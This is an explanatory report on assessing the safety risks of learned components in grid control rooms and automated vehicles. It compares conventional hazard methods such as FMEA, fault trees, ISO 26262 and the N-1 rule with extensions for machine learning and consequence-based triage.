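# Assessing the risks of machine learning in power grids and automated vehicles

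## Learned components in grids and vehicles, and what a risk assessment does

Electricity grids and automated vehicles increasingly depend on learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. To build one that forecasts electricity demand, engineers collect several years of demand and weather records and run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its output is close to actual demand. This is called machine learning.

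A risk assessment is an organised attempt to find out how a system could cause harm, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and what to do about it. The power and vehicle industries have done these assessments for decades, using methods such as fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, which focus on parts that break. These methods work less well for learned components, because a model's forecast can be badly wrong on an unusual day even when all the hardware and software works as designed.

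### Uses in the control room

The staff of a grid control room keep supply equal to demand from second to second and decide hours ahead which power stations to start. Machine learning is now routine in the forecasting they depend on. The trade publication Utility Dive lists load forecasting, weather forecasting and the management of trees near power lines among utilities' current uses of neural networks. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's load, also forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), these tools average the results of seven models, forecast from two hours to a week ahead, and use an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

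Anomaly detection, the automatic search for unusual readings, has a more mixed record. ERCOT checks its real-time market prices with hand-written rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A learned replacement was still in development in August 2025. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that PJM staff tried anomaly detection on local demand and could watch the anomalies move with a storm. The result gave operators nothing to act on, and PJM dropped the project. The paper also describes a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids very well on some interfaces, but PJM ended that project because it had no dedicated staff to maintain the model.

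Systems that advise operators are mostly at the trial or planning stage. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. ERCOT describes language models that would recommend actions in an emergency, but only as a possibility. In December 2024, MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, put a digital assistant for its control room on a list of applications. PJM's five-year strategy, *Shaping a Powerful Change* (August 2026), promises more AI and automation to "strengthen and accelerate human judgment", and PJM's aims include a control room with AI decision support.

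Direct control by a learned component is even rarer. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. Their main example of success is Entergy Louisiana, a utility that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail and to reroute power around trouble. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, though that figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it.

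The international evidence is older and less detailed. CIGRE, a worldwide association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. Its paper *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on that survey. CIGRE's working group then chose five uses for their maturity and interest to the sector: forecasting renewable energy, checking whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms, visually inspecting equipment, and relieving overloaded lines.

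### Forecasting at MISO and PJM

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, described forecasting at MISO and PJM in a November 2024 white paper on machine learning. MISO has since given its models a larger role in daily operations.

Both operators care most about net load, which is the electricity demand left for other generation to cover after subtracting wind and solar output. To guard against forecast errors, an operator pays for reserve, which is generating capacity that stands ready. MISO used to require a fixed quantity, but it now calculates a Normal and a High level for each hour of the day in each season, as its *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) explains. A machine-learning model predicts a day ahead how uncertain each hour will be. For hours that the model labels high, MISO raises its short-term reserve,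 which covers surprises over 30 minutes to three hours, to the High level before the day-ahead market closes at 10:30 in the morning, so the label changes how much capacity the market buys. Staff also receive a recommendation, based on the same forecast, on how much spare capacity to line up for the next day.

MISO derives the levels themselves from its record of past errors. For the reserve that covers ten-minute swings, the calculation starts from this quantity:

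net-load error = load error − (wind error + solar error)

Each error is the actual value minus the forecast. If demand is 300 MW above forecast, wind is 200 MW below, and solar is as expected, the net-load error is 300 − (−200) = 500 MW. MISO sets the Normal level at the 95th percentile of these errors and the High level at the 97th, and adds an allowance for thermal plants that do not follow their instructions. The errors come from the same season of the last two years, with 70% of the weight on the more recent year. In May 2026, MISO expected to start using learned forecasts to switch this reserve between levels in June, and to do the same in September for regulation reserve, which corrects imbalances within seconds to minutes.

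The day-ahead model predicts a broader quantity, which MISO calls net uncertainty. *Dynamic Reserve* (2026), a paper on the MISO scheme, lists its components as errors in the load and renewable forecasts, generator outages, variable exchanges with neighbours, and limits on transmission. From January 2024 MISO applied the model only to the hour of peak load. In March 2026 it extended the method to all hours, and an example from that month in *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) shows why. On 16 March the model labelled the peak hour, which ended at 20:00, as medium, but it labelled nine earlier hours, from late morning to early evening, as high. MISO therefore treated the day as high, though the peak hour alone would have made it medium.

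The model's record is uneven. Campbell, who manages operational risk assessment at MISO, reports that it performed well during Winter Storm Enzo in January 2025. That autumn, its risk predictions were 92% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the six high-risk days, according to a MISO slide reproduced in a legal filing, Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*. RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* also reports six missed predictions and MISO's view that the predictor needs improvement. The 92% is less impressive than it looks because a rule that never predicted high risk would have been right about whether a day was high-risk on 85 of the 91 days from September to November, or 93%.

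PJM's published figures are for demand, not net load. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put its average load forecast error for June 2026 at 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at the daily peak. At 150 GW of demand, an error of 2.09% would be about 3 GW, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Monthly averages also hide the errors on the days that matter most. RTO Insider's reports under the heading *load forecast error* give an error of 1.17% for hourly peaks in November 2025, but relatively high errors during a winter storm in late January, when PJM overestimated load. An overestimate usually just costs money, but an underestimate of the same size could leave the grid short of power.

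MISO also guards against bad input from outside. It buys wind and solar forecasts from vendors, and its own software switches to another vendor when a forecast is missing, unstable or poor. According to Campbell, switching avoided about 350 MW of wind forecast error in some cases.

### Uses in automated vehicles

Engineers usually divide the driving task into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, which might include a cyclist 20 metres ahead, a red light and the edge of the lane. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed.

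Ordinary new cars rely on learned perception for automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, with a human driver responsible throughout. Driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers in a limited number of cities, also use learned prediction. Developers differ most in their approach to planning. Some use a learned component to propose paths and hand-written rules to reject the dangerous ones. Others train one large network that turns camera images almost directly into steering and braking. They either offer it in cars whose driver must supervise it or test it with a safety driver on board. Outside mapped service areas, driving with no one at the wheel is still mostly limited to trials.

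### Two running examples

One grid component and one vehicle component will serve as examples throughout. Both are simplified, and their numbers are illustrations.

The net-load forecaster runs in a grid operator's control room and uses weather forecasts, recent demand, the calendar, and the wind and solar capacity installed in the region. For each hour of the next day, it predicts the net load in megawatts and estimates how far off that prediction could be. Operators use both to decide how much reserve to hold. Suppose the forecast for 18:00 is 90 GW of demand, 15 GW of wind and 5 GW of solar, for a net load of 70 GW, and the operator holds 3 GW of reserve. If cloud cuts solar output to 2 GW and demand is 1 GW higher than forecast, other generation has to cover 74 GW. The operator is then 1 GW short and must import power, start fast plants or disconnect customers.

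The object detector is part of a vehicle that brakes by itself. Many times a second, it takes in camera images and lists the objects in them, each with a type, a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software discards objects that score below a threshold, tracks the rest from image to image, and requests braking when the time to a collision becomes too short. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, and with firm braking (7 m/s²) it stops in about 14 metres. If the detector first reports a pedestrian half a second late, the car travels another 7 metres before it begins to slow, so a late detection can do as much damage as a missed one. A lower threshold would make some detections earlier but also let through more false ones, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind.

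### Terms

The table defines the main terms of risk assessment and applies each to the two examples. "Operational design domain" comes from vehicle engineering, and the grid example uses the term by analogy.

| Term | Meaning | Net-load forecaster | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | The grid enters the evening with too little reserve | The car approaches a pedestrian without braking |
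| Risk | The likelihood of a harm, taken together with its severity | A chance of one in ten each year that 100,000 homes lose power for two hours | One serious injury to a pedestrian per 100 million km |
| Malfunction | Behaviour that departs from the design because a part or its software has a fault | A failed data link supplies yesterday's weather | A loose connector blanks the camera image |
| Insufficiency | A shortfall of a function that works as built but is not good enough for a situation it meets | The model underrates how far wildfire smoke cuts solar output | The detector gives a low score to a person crouching by a van |
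| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in use | New data centres keep demand high all night | The maker starts selling the car in a country full of three-wheeled taxis |
| Operational design domain | The stated conditions under which the developer intends the system to work | Temperatures from −15 to 40 °C, with solar capacity close to that in the training data | Mapped city streets, daylight, no snow, up to 60 km/h |

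A hazard does not always cause harm. A grid with too little reserve runs normally if the evening's forecast is accurate, and a car that fails to brake may miss the pedestrian by luck. An assessor who counts only outages and injuries will overlook most of the times the system was in danger.

Malfunctions and insufficiencies need different remedies. A technician can fix the malfunction by replacing the loose connector, which restores the detector to its original performance. But even a detector with no faulty parts would give the crouching person a low score. To address that insufficiency, the developer has to retrain the detector, add another sensor, or restrict where the car may drive. The smoke and the crouching posture are triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

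Distribution shift can be sudden or slow. During the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020, weekday peak load in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average. Walter and colleagues use this episode to show how a model's performance declines once its training data no longer resemble current conditions. A shift that builds up over time, such as the one caused by the spread of rooftop solar panels, is usually called drift.

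### The steps of an assessment

Most guides set out the same five steps for handling risks, in the same order: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and monitor. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, uses "risk assessment" for only the first three, but in everyday use the term often covers all five, as it does here.

For the forecaster, an assessor might identify the risk of "too little reserve on a winter evening because the model underestimates heating demand in extreme cold". The assessor then analyses how often that could happen and how bad it would be. To estimate how often, the assessor could compare past forecasts with real demand on the coldest evenings only, since a full-year average would hide the errors on those evenings, and then work out how often the error would have exceeded the reserve. The organisation evaluates the risk by comparing it with a limit set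 beforehand. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it, for instance with a rule that adds reserve below a certain temperature whatever the model predicts. It then monitors whether the rule works and whether the estimates still hold as customers install heat pumps. The assessor may need to return to an earlier step at any point in this process.

Organisations often start this sequence late, after an accident has revealed the hazard, whereas a proactive assessment finds the hazard before an incident occurs. MISO's six missed days came to light in a tally of the season's results. Before the model went into service, an assessor could have asked its developers how many high-risk days the training data contained, since such days are rare. The assessor could also have asked what would happen on a day whose trouble came in the afternoon, since the model judged a day by its peak hour. Neither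 issue necessarily explains the six misses, but the assessor could have tested the developers' answers on old data.

The same approach works for the detector. Before the car goes on sale, an assessor can list people and objects that rarely appear in the training images, such as a mobility scooter, a child in a carnival costume or a pedestrian half hidden behind an open car door. The assessor can then put dummies of them in front of the car on a closed track.

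## What conventional methods assume, and where learned components break the assumptions

Engineers in the power and vehicle industries rely heavily on four methods to identify hazards: failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees, the hazard analysis in the vehicle standard ISO 26262, and the grid's N-1 rule. All four predate the routine use of machine learning in these industries. Together they make five assumptions that hold fairly well for a relay or a brake valve but can fail for a learned component, so an assessor can follow every step correctly and still miss the most likely hazard.

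### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and Ford later adapted it for cars, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) recounts. Engineers still use it widely, and the engineering society SAE International published a new edition of its standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, in May 2026.

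The analyst takes the parts of a system one at a time and lists the ways each could fail. For each failure mode, the analyst records the cause and effect and gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates how bad the effect would be, occurrence rates how often the cause arises, and detection rates how likely existing checks are to catch the failure in time, where a 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. The analyst multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes this procedure for machine-learning systems.

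Here is part of an analysis for the vehicle with the object detector, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loose connector blanks the camera image | The car brakes for no one | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| A film of dirt covers the lens | The detector reports distant objects late | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| The detector gives a low score to a person crouching by a van | The car does not brake for that person | 10 | ? | 9 | ? |

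The connector gets a low number despite its severity because the car's software detects a blank image at once. Very different failures can also get the same number. A rare fatal failure (10 × 2 × 3) and a common nuisance (3 × 5 × 4) could both score 60. For this reason, the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the product with an Action Priority, which rates each combination of scores as high, medium or low priority, as the software company itemis explains.

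Neither scheme helps fill in the question marks. The connector's supplier can estimate how often connectors work loose, but how often the detector misses a crouching person depends on how many people crouch beside vans where the car is driven, what they wear, and the light. For the missed person, an occurrence score of 2 gives a risk priority number of 180, just above that of the dirty lens, while a score of 6 gives 540.

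### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add when small. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

For the net-load forecaster, the unwanted event might be that the evening begins with too little reserve. Suppose the weather feed fails on 1 evening in 100, and the automatic switch to a backup feed fails 1 time in 50. Both have to fail, so this branch contributes 1 in 5,000. If the forecasting server also hangs unnoticed on 1 evening in 10,000, the total is 3 in 10,000, or about one evening every nine years. An analyst who considered only equipment failures could stop there. But suppose the forecaster also underestimates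 net load by more than the reserve on 1 evening in 200, even with good data and working hardware. Adding that event to the tree raises the total to 53 in 10,000, or about two evenings a year.

Analysts of aircraft systems normally include only hardware failures in their fault trees, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). Developers guard against software errors by following a process whose rigor depends on how severe the consequences would be, without assigning the errors probabilities. Pai departs from this practice for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The fault tree includes the learned sign detector's failure to confirm a sign, with a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

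### The hazard analysis of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Developers use its hazard analysis to set safety goals and later use FMEA to look for weaknesses in the design, according to itemis.

The analyst pairs a malfunction with a driving situation and rates the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, rates how often the situation arises. Controllability, from C0 to C3, rates how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D has the strictest development requirements. A pair in the top class on all three scales gets D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management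 is enough.

Suppose the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic. The injuries could be fatal (S3), and the car spends much of its time in such traffic (E4). If an attentive driver can usually brake instead, an analyst might choose C2, which gives level C. In a driverless car no one can step in, so the rating becomes C3 and the level rises to D.

For level D, the standard also sets a target for random hardware failures: fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A detector that encounters 20 pedestrians an hour and misses 1 in 10,000 would miss one every 500 hours. Most of the missed pedestrians would be far away or safely on the pavement, but to match the hardware target, fewer than one in 200,000 misses could be dangerous.

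The target does not apply to such misses if nothing is broken. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) note in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that in ISO 26262 both failure (a lost function) and degradation (reduced performance) result from a fault. Vehicle engineers use ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in particular.

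### The N-1 rule

Grid operators plan so that the system can cope with the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N stands for the full set of elements. In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) includes this rule. Operators keep a contingency list of possible losses and simulate them. After each loss, the remaining elements must be able to handle the new situation without breaching the system's security limits.

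Suppose that on the evening when the forecaster predicted 70 GW and the operator held 3 GW of reserve, the largest power station was producing 1.6 GW. Losing that station would have left 1.4 GW of reserve, so the plan passed this check. But cloud and extra demand left the grid 1 GW short even though every element stayed in service.

The regulation defines a fault as a short circuit, a broken conductor, an interrupted circuit or an intermittent connection that puts an element permanently out of use. A forecast error is none of these, so it is not included on the contingency list. The operator can apply the N-1 rule without knowing failure rates, which is an advantage over a fault tree. But the operator needs a complete list of the elements, and the rule assumes that they fail one at a time.

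### Hazards with no failed part

All four methods assume that failures come from faulty parts. An insufficiency, such as the detector's low score for a crouching person, occurs without any part being faulty. The grid's shortage came from the solar and demand errors combined, since neither alone would have exceeded the reserve.

Analysts can get around this by treating the insufficiency itself as a failure mode, as *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) proposes. The hazard then appears in the FMEA table, but its severity is hard to score because it depends on the surroundings. *The missing link* (2021) points out that failing to detect another vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but harmless when it is far away. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) therefore applies FMEA to misread signs across different driving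 scenarios. Reading a 60 km/h limit as 120, for example, could lead to dangerous speeding. A thorough analysis would need a complete or at least representative set of scenes, and *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* identifies finding such a set as the difficulty with FMEA for driverless vehicles.

Hazards that arise from interactions are not new to the grid. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, found no single root cause. Operators had damped oscillations on the grid, but the measures they used also raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range. Many wind and solar plants ran on a fixed setting and did not respond to the rising voltage. Staff had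 to manually connect the coils that lower voltage, and about 42% of that capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. Three groups of generators with a combined output of about 2,000 MW then disconnected within 20 seconds, and a cascade followed.

The investigators did not attribute the blackout to machine learning, and they found equipment whose protection settings did not meet the requirements. Still, an analyst who examined each part separately would have had trouble foreseeing the blackout. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that the most serious vulnerabilities of AI in critical infrastructure likewise arise less from outright malfunction than from design and interaction, though its argument is theoretical and includes no count of incidents. Systems-theoretic process analysis, which *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts with FMEA, addresses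 this problem by looking for unsafe states of the whole system.

### Failure rates that change with the weather

A conventional analysis assumes that each part has a stable failure rate, which its supplier estimates from tests and field records. Actual rates vary with conditions. For example, a connector corrodes faster near the sea, but engineers know most of the stresses that matter and can correct for them. The miss rate of a learned detector depends on what is in front of the camera, and it can change a hundredfold when a storm arrives.

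Suppose the detector misses 1 in 10,000 objects in clear weather (0.01%) and 1 in 100 in heavy rain (1%). Its average miss rate is:

average = (share of clear weather × 0.01%) + (share of rain × 1%)

If a detector misses 1% of objects in heavy rain and 0.01% otherwise, its average miss rate depends on how often it rains heavily. Assuming the car meets objects at the same rate in all weather, the average is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.0199% in a region where it rains heavily 1% of the time. Where it rains heavily 10% of the time, the same detector's average is 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.109%, about 5.5 times as high. A manufacturer that tested only in the drier region could truthfully report about 2 misses per 10,000 objects, while customers in the wetter region would experience about 11. Even in the drier region, the average is a poor guide to the risk for someone crossing the road in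 a downpour, when the miss rate is about 50 times the average.

The occurrence score in an FMEA has the same problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates failures on a scale from unlikely (below 0.01%) to inevitable (above 5%). On that scale, the detector is on the edge of the lowest category in clear weather and well above it in rain.

Pai gives the general formula. A model that no longer learns always produces the same output for the same input, so the model itself has no randomness. Its probability of failure is the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

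P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x for which the output is wrong

Training determines which inputs count toward a learned component's failure probability, but how likely each input is depends on where and when the component is used. Pai concludes that an analyst may use a constant failure probability for the component in a fault tree only while the mix of inputs stays stable.

Rain is only one of the conditions that matter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also lists lighting and geography, and Schubert and colleagues add the time of day and the vehicle's speed. An analyst can record the miss rate for each condition and how common the condition is, then recalculate the average for each place where the car will be sold. The average will still be wrong if the analyst has overlooked a condition.

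### Redundant parts that fail together

Engineers often add a second part as insurance against the failure of the first. How much this helps depends on the assumption that redundant parts fail independently. Two detection channels that each miss 1 object in 1,000 will both miss the same object only 1 time in a million if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause that affects both channels at once:

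joint miss rate = (0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

When some misses have a shared cause, the two channels both miss about 1 object in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their misses were independent. Adding the second channel therefore cuts misses by a factor of ten, when the analyst expected a factor of a thousand. Even if only 1% of misses have a shared cause, both channels miss about 1 object in 91,000, which is still eleven times the rate the analyst expected.

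Learned components can share a cause of failure in many ways. Two detectors trained on the same images are both likely to miss a crouching person if those images contain none. Two cameras behind the same windscreen get the same glare. In the control room, ERCOT averages seven models, which reduces errors that differ from model to model but cannot remove an error that all seven get from a shared weather forecast.

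The assumption that errors are independent can fail for successive camera images. In Pai's aircraft system, software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the paper's formula gives a failure to confirm about 1 time in 20,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 5,000. But the images are taken close together and show the same sign in the same light. In the extreme case, the detector would miss the sign in all 12 images or in none. It would still miss 10% of images, but the system would fail to confirm 1 sign in 10, which is 2,000 times as often. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. The formula is for setting the detector's requirements, and developers have to verify the finished system on data that preserve the dependence between images.

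Grid rules already cover shared causes to some extent. The European Commission uses the term "exceptional contingency" for several simultaneous contingencies with a common cause. A storm that brings down two lines would count, but a misleading weather forecast that affects every solar plant in the region would not, because each plant still works.

### Components without a full specification

Conventional software engineering assumes that a full specification exists, so testers can check the program against each requirement. But no one can specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers provide labelled examples instead. A detector can learn those examples well and still not recognise a person in a posture that none of them shows. The car may then fail to brake even though the code that runs the detector meets every written requirement.

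Pai describes the correct answers as a function that exists in principle but is usually unknown. Developers therefore cannot check a model against this function for every input and have to estimate the model's error from samples. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) says vehicle standards make this harder because they often assume that a system's behavior is deterministic and well understood.

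It is easier to set and check a requirement for the forecaster than for the detector. An operator can require the forecast to be no more than 3 GW too low on at least 199 evenings in 200, and can check each forecast against the actual net load the next day. A car's failure to detect someone usually goes unnoticed unless the car hits them or an engineer later reviews the recording. The forecaster's requirement limits its errors but doesn't specify how to forecast solar output under wildfire smoke, so a tester cannot tell from a year without smoke whether the forecaster will meet the requirement in a smoky year.

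### Changes after the assessment

An assessment is valid only while the system stays as it was when assessed, so manufacturers repeat the relevant analysis when an engineer changes a part. SAE International's standard *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* calls the method "a dynamic and living process", so a team that stops updating its FMEA tables after the product launch is misusing the method.

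The risk from a learned component can change even when no one has modified the system. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region with ten times as much heavy rain, the average miss rate rises by a factor of 5.5, but the parts list and the software version stay the same. Similarly, the forecaster can become less accurate as households install heat pumps. If a procedure requires a new analysis only after an engineering change, neither of these changes would trigger one.

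Deliberate changes to a learned component also have wider effects than changes to a conventional one. A technician who replaces a connector can be confident that the rest of the car will work as before. Retraining the detector to recognise crouching people adjusts numbers throughout the model, which may make it worse at recognising cyclists. The analyst therefore has to recheck everything the detector does.

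### What the older methods still do well

Conventional methods are still useful because a learned component depends on cameras, cables, clocks and power supplies, which fail in familiar ways. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) uses FMEA to identify how a vehicle's camera can fail and the effects of each failure. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* groups the causes of a faulty prediction into hardware failure, improper input and an unstable model. Conventional analysis deals well with hardware failure and with many improper inputs, such as a frozen image or yesterday's weather data.

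Grid operators also never assumed that their forecasts were perfect. Reserve covers an imbalance whether it comes from a broken generator or a wrong forecast. Under the European Commission's regulation, a grid enters an alert state when its reserve capacity falls, for whatever reason, by more than 20% for longer than 30 minutes and the operator cannot compensate. For a grid with 3 GW of reserve, that means a loss of more than 0.6 GW.

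This defence is strongest when the amount of reserve does not depend on the model. At MISO, a learned model now helps to set it. On a day with unfamiliar smoke, such a model might predict too much solar output and also underestimate how uncertain its prediction is, so the operator would hold less reserve on a day when it needs more. Suppose the forecast is badly wrong on 1 day in 20 and the reserve is too low on 1 day in 20. If the two always have the same cause, they coincide on 1 day in 20, rather than the 1 day in 400 that an analyst would expect if they were treated as independent.

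### Extensions for machine learning

Schmitt, Seifert and their colleagues, most of them at the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, have extended FMEA to the development of learned components. They started from process FMEA, in which an analyst goes through the steps of a production line instead of the parts of a product. Their ML FMEA treats model development as an eleven-step process, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field. For each step, a template lists failure modes, their possible causes and good practices that could prevent them. The team using the template then scores severity, occurrence and detection as usual.

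The detector's trouble with heavy rain could enter this analysis at several points:

| Development step | What could go wrong | Good practice in the ML FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The training images include too little heavy rain | Deliberately sample varied and rare conditions |
| Validate model | The test images also lack rain, so the results look too good | Use independent data and test in the real world |
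| Analyse model feedback | No one notices that cars are driving in more rain than before | Monitor for drift |

This gives the team something to act on before the car goes on sale, but the occurrence score now means something different. In the first row, it rates how often a team collects too few images of rain, not how often the car misses a pedestrian. A team could score well on every step and still not know the detector's miss rate.

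Schmitt and colleagues do not present the ML FMEA as a stand-alone tool, and in 2025 they wrote that they still had to demonstrate its benefits in practice. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to automated vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a preliminary step for defining the problem and analysing hazards across the whole system, and another step for producing the correct answers a model learns from. It also introduces scoring criteria specific to machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. The abstract's description of the method as "proven" is its developers' own assessment.

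Other extensions deal with the finished component. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a version of FMEA by Salay and colleagues that identifies failure modes and risk levels in a perception model. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) cites Zeller's Component Fault and Deficiency Tree, which analyzes faults and insufficiencies together.

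The extensions most fully address the assumption that failures come from parts, since the analysis can now include hazards that arise when nothing is broken. They partly address the assumption that the system stays as assessed, because the team must now plan for monitoring and retraining. The 2026 additions also help with the missing specification by requiring the team to define the problem and the correct answers, though the definition will never cover every posture and kind of weather.

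The ML FMEA mostly keeps the assumption of a stable failure rate. A single occurrence score covers both clear weather and rain unless the team gives each condition its own row. Pai's approach is better here because it ties the failure probability to a stated mix of inputs.

The ML FMEA does not solve the problem of independence either, because the team examines failure modes one at a time. A fault tree is more useful for this because the analyst can add the shared cause as a separate event, as engineers have long done for two pumps on one power supply. To estimate the probability of that event, the developer can run both detection channels on the same difficult images and count how often they miss the same person.

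## Deciding how much analysis a use needs, by consequence and autonomy

A large utility can have dozens of learned components in use or on trial, and a full hazard analysis of each would take more engineers than it has. Consequence-first triage is a quick way to divide the effort. For each use, the assessor first asks what the worst credible outcome would be if the component were wrong, and how freely the component may act. The assessor then estimates likelihood, which is the hardest number to get early on. Before any testing, no one knows how often an object detector will miss a person crouching by a van, but it is already clear that one miss could kill someone.

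### Worst credible outcomes and freedom to act

The worst credible outcome is the most serious harm that people who know the system can trace, step by step, from a wrong output. On the evening when the net-load forecast left the grid 1 GW short, the operator would have had to disconnect several hundred thousand homes if neighbouring grids had no power to sell and the fast plants were already running. That outcome is credible because all of this could happen in one evening. The assessor leaves out a blackout lasting weeks because it would need many other failures unrelated to the forecast.

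The assessor should trace the consequences of both missed hazards and false alarms. As Stewart and colleagues describe, utilities in California cut power in high wind and drought because a line fault could start a wildfire. A model that misses such a day could contribute to deaths in a fire, but a false alarm cuts power to people who rely on medical equipment at home.

A component's autonomy depends on whether someone can stop a wrong output before it takes effect. The component may only inform people, recommend an action for them to approve, act while someone supervises, or act before anyone could react. The time people have to respond is a better guide to its autonomy than the wording of the design document. An operator with an hour to consider a reserve recommendation can compare it with yesterday's, but one with ten seconds to approve an action while forty alarms sound will probably just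 approve it.

### The Idaho National Laboratory method

In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues published a triage method for electric utilities. They begin by considering how a tool can fail by being unavailable, inaccurate or late. How much each failure matters depends on the job. Staff who lose a fault-location tool can probably work out the location by hand, but losing the outage management system could leave customers without power for longer. An inaccurate fault location can send a crew to dig in the wrong place. A planning study can wait, but a tool that detects a fallen line in fire season has to react at once.

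The team then judges the consequences against nine criteria: the size and length of an outage, safety, equipment damage, privacy, loss of critical data, cost, reliability statistics, customer satisfaction, and how hard it becomes to reason about the system. The last criterion is unusual, but operators who don't understand why a controller acted will take longer to recover from its mistakes.

Each use gets a colour from green to red. In the report's worked example, predictive maintenance is green, a tool that validates models against a shared data store is yellow, fault location is orange, and autonomous grid control is red. Stewart and colleagues chose these colours using their own judgement and warn that a use they call moderate could be high at another utility.

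An appendix applies the method to eleven uses in a table with ten columns for what could go wrong, all of them types of attack, such as feeding a model false data. Some entries, though, describe well-meant corrections by staff that train a model badly. The appendix lists model drift as a risk of forecasting, but no column covers a forecast that is wrong because the smoke is unfamiliar. An assessor who adopts the table should therefore add columns for a tool that is unavailable, wrong or late without any attacker. The assessor should also check the rows before copying them, because the descriptions for cybersecurity operations are about thermostats and household demand and appear to belong to customer load management.

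The ranking guides how much people supervise the tool and where it runs. Stewart and colleagues would let software send outage texts on its own but keep a person in charge of any tool that controls a transmission breaker. Their deployment taxonomy assigns low-consequence uses to the public cloud, moderately high-consequence uses to a utility's own premises, and high-consequence uses to devices in the field. A model in a substation responds quickly and keeps working when communications fail. But the same model makes the same mistakes in a substation as in the cloud, and a field device may only have room for a smaller model.

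Whatever its rank, every system should have a manual override and should hand control to people or to simple rules when its outputs look abnormal or its confidence is low. For critical functions, Stewart and colleagues also want a second model of a different design, or the old control system as a backup.

### The Cognito workbook

Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, turned this method into forms that a utility's staff can fill in. The workbook, which Idaho National Laboratory produced with the consultancy ScottMadden, has five steps:

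1. Staff rate how well the utility does a job today, such as field operations, and describe a problem that AI might solve.
2. They choose a matching use from a catalogue, which lists its consequence level (Low, Moderate, High or Highest) and the maturity of the technology.
3. They answer questions about risk management, and then about data and infrastructure, funding, skills, compliance and objectives.
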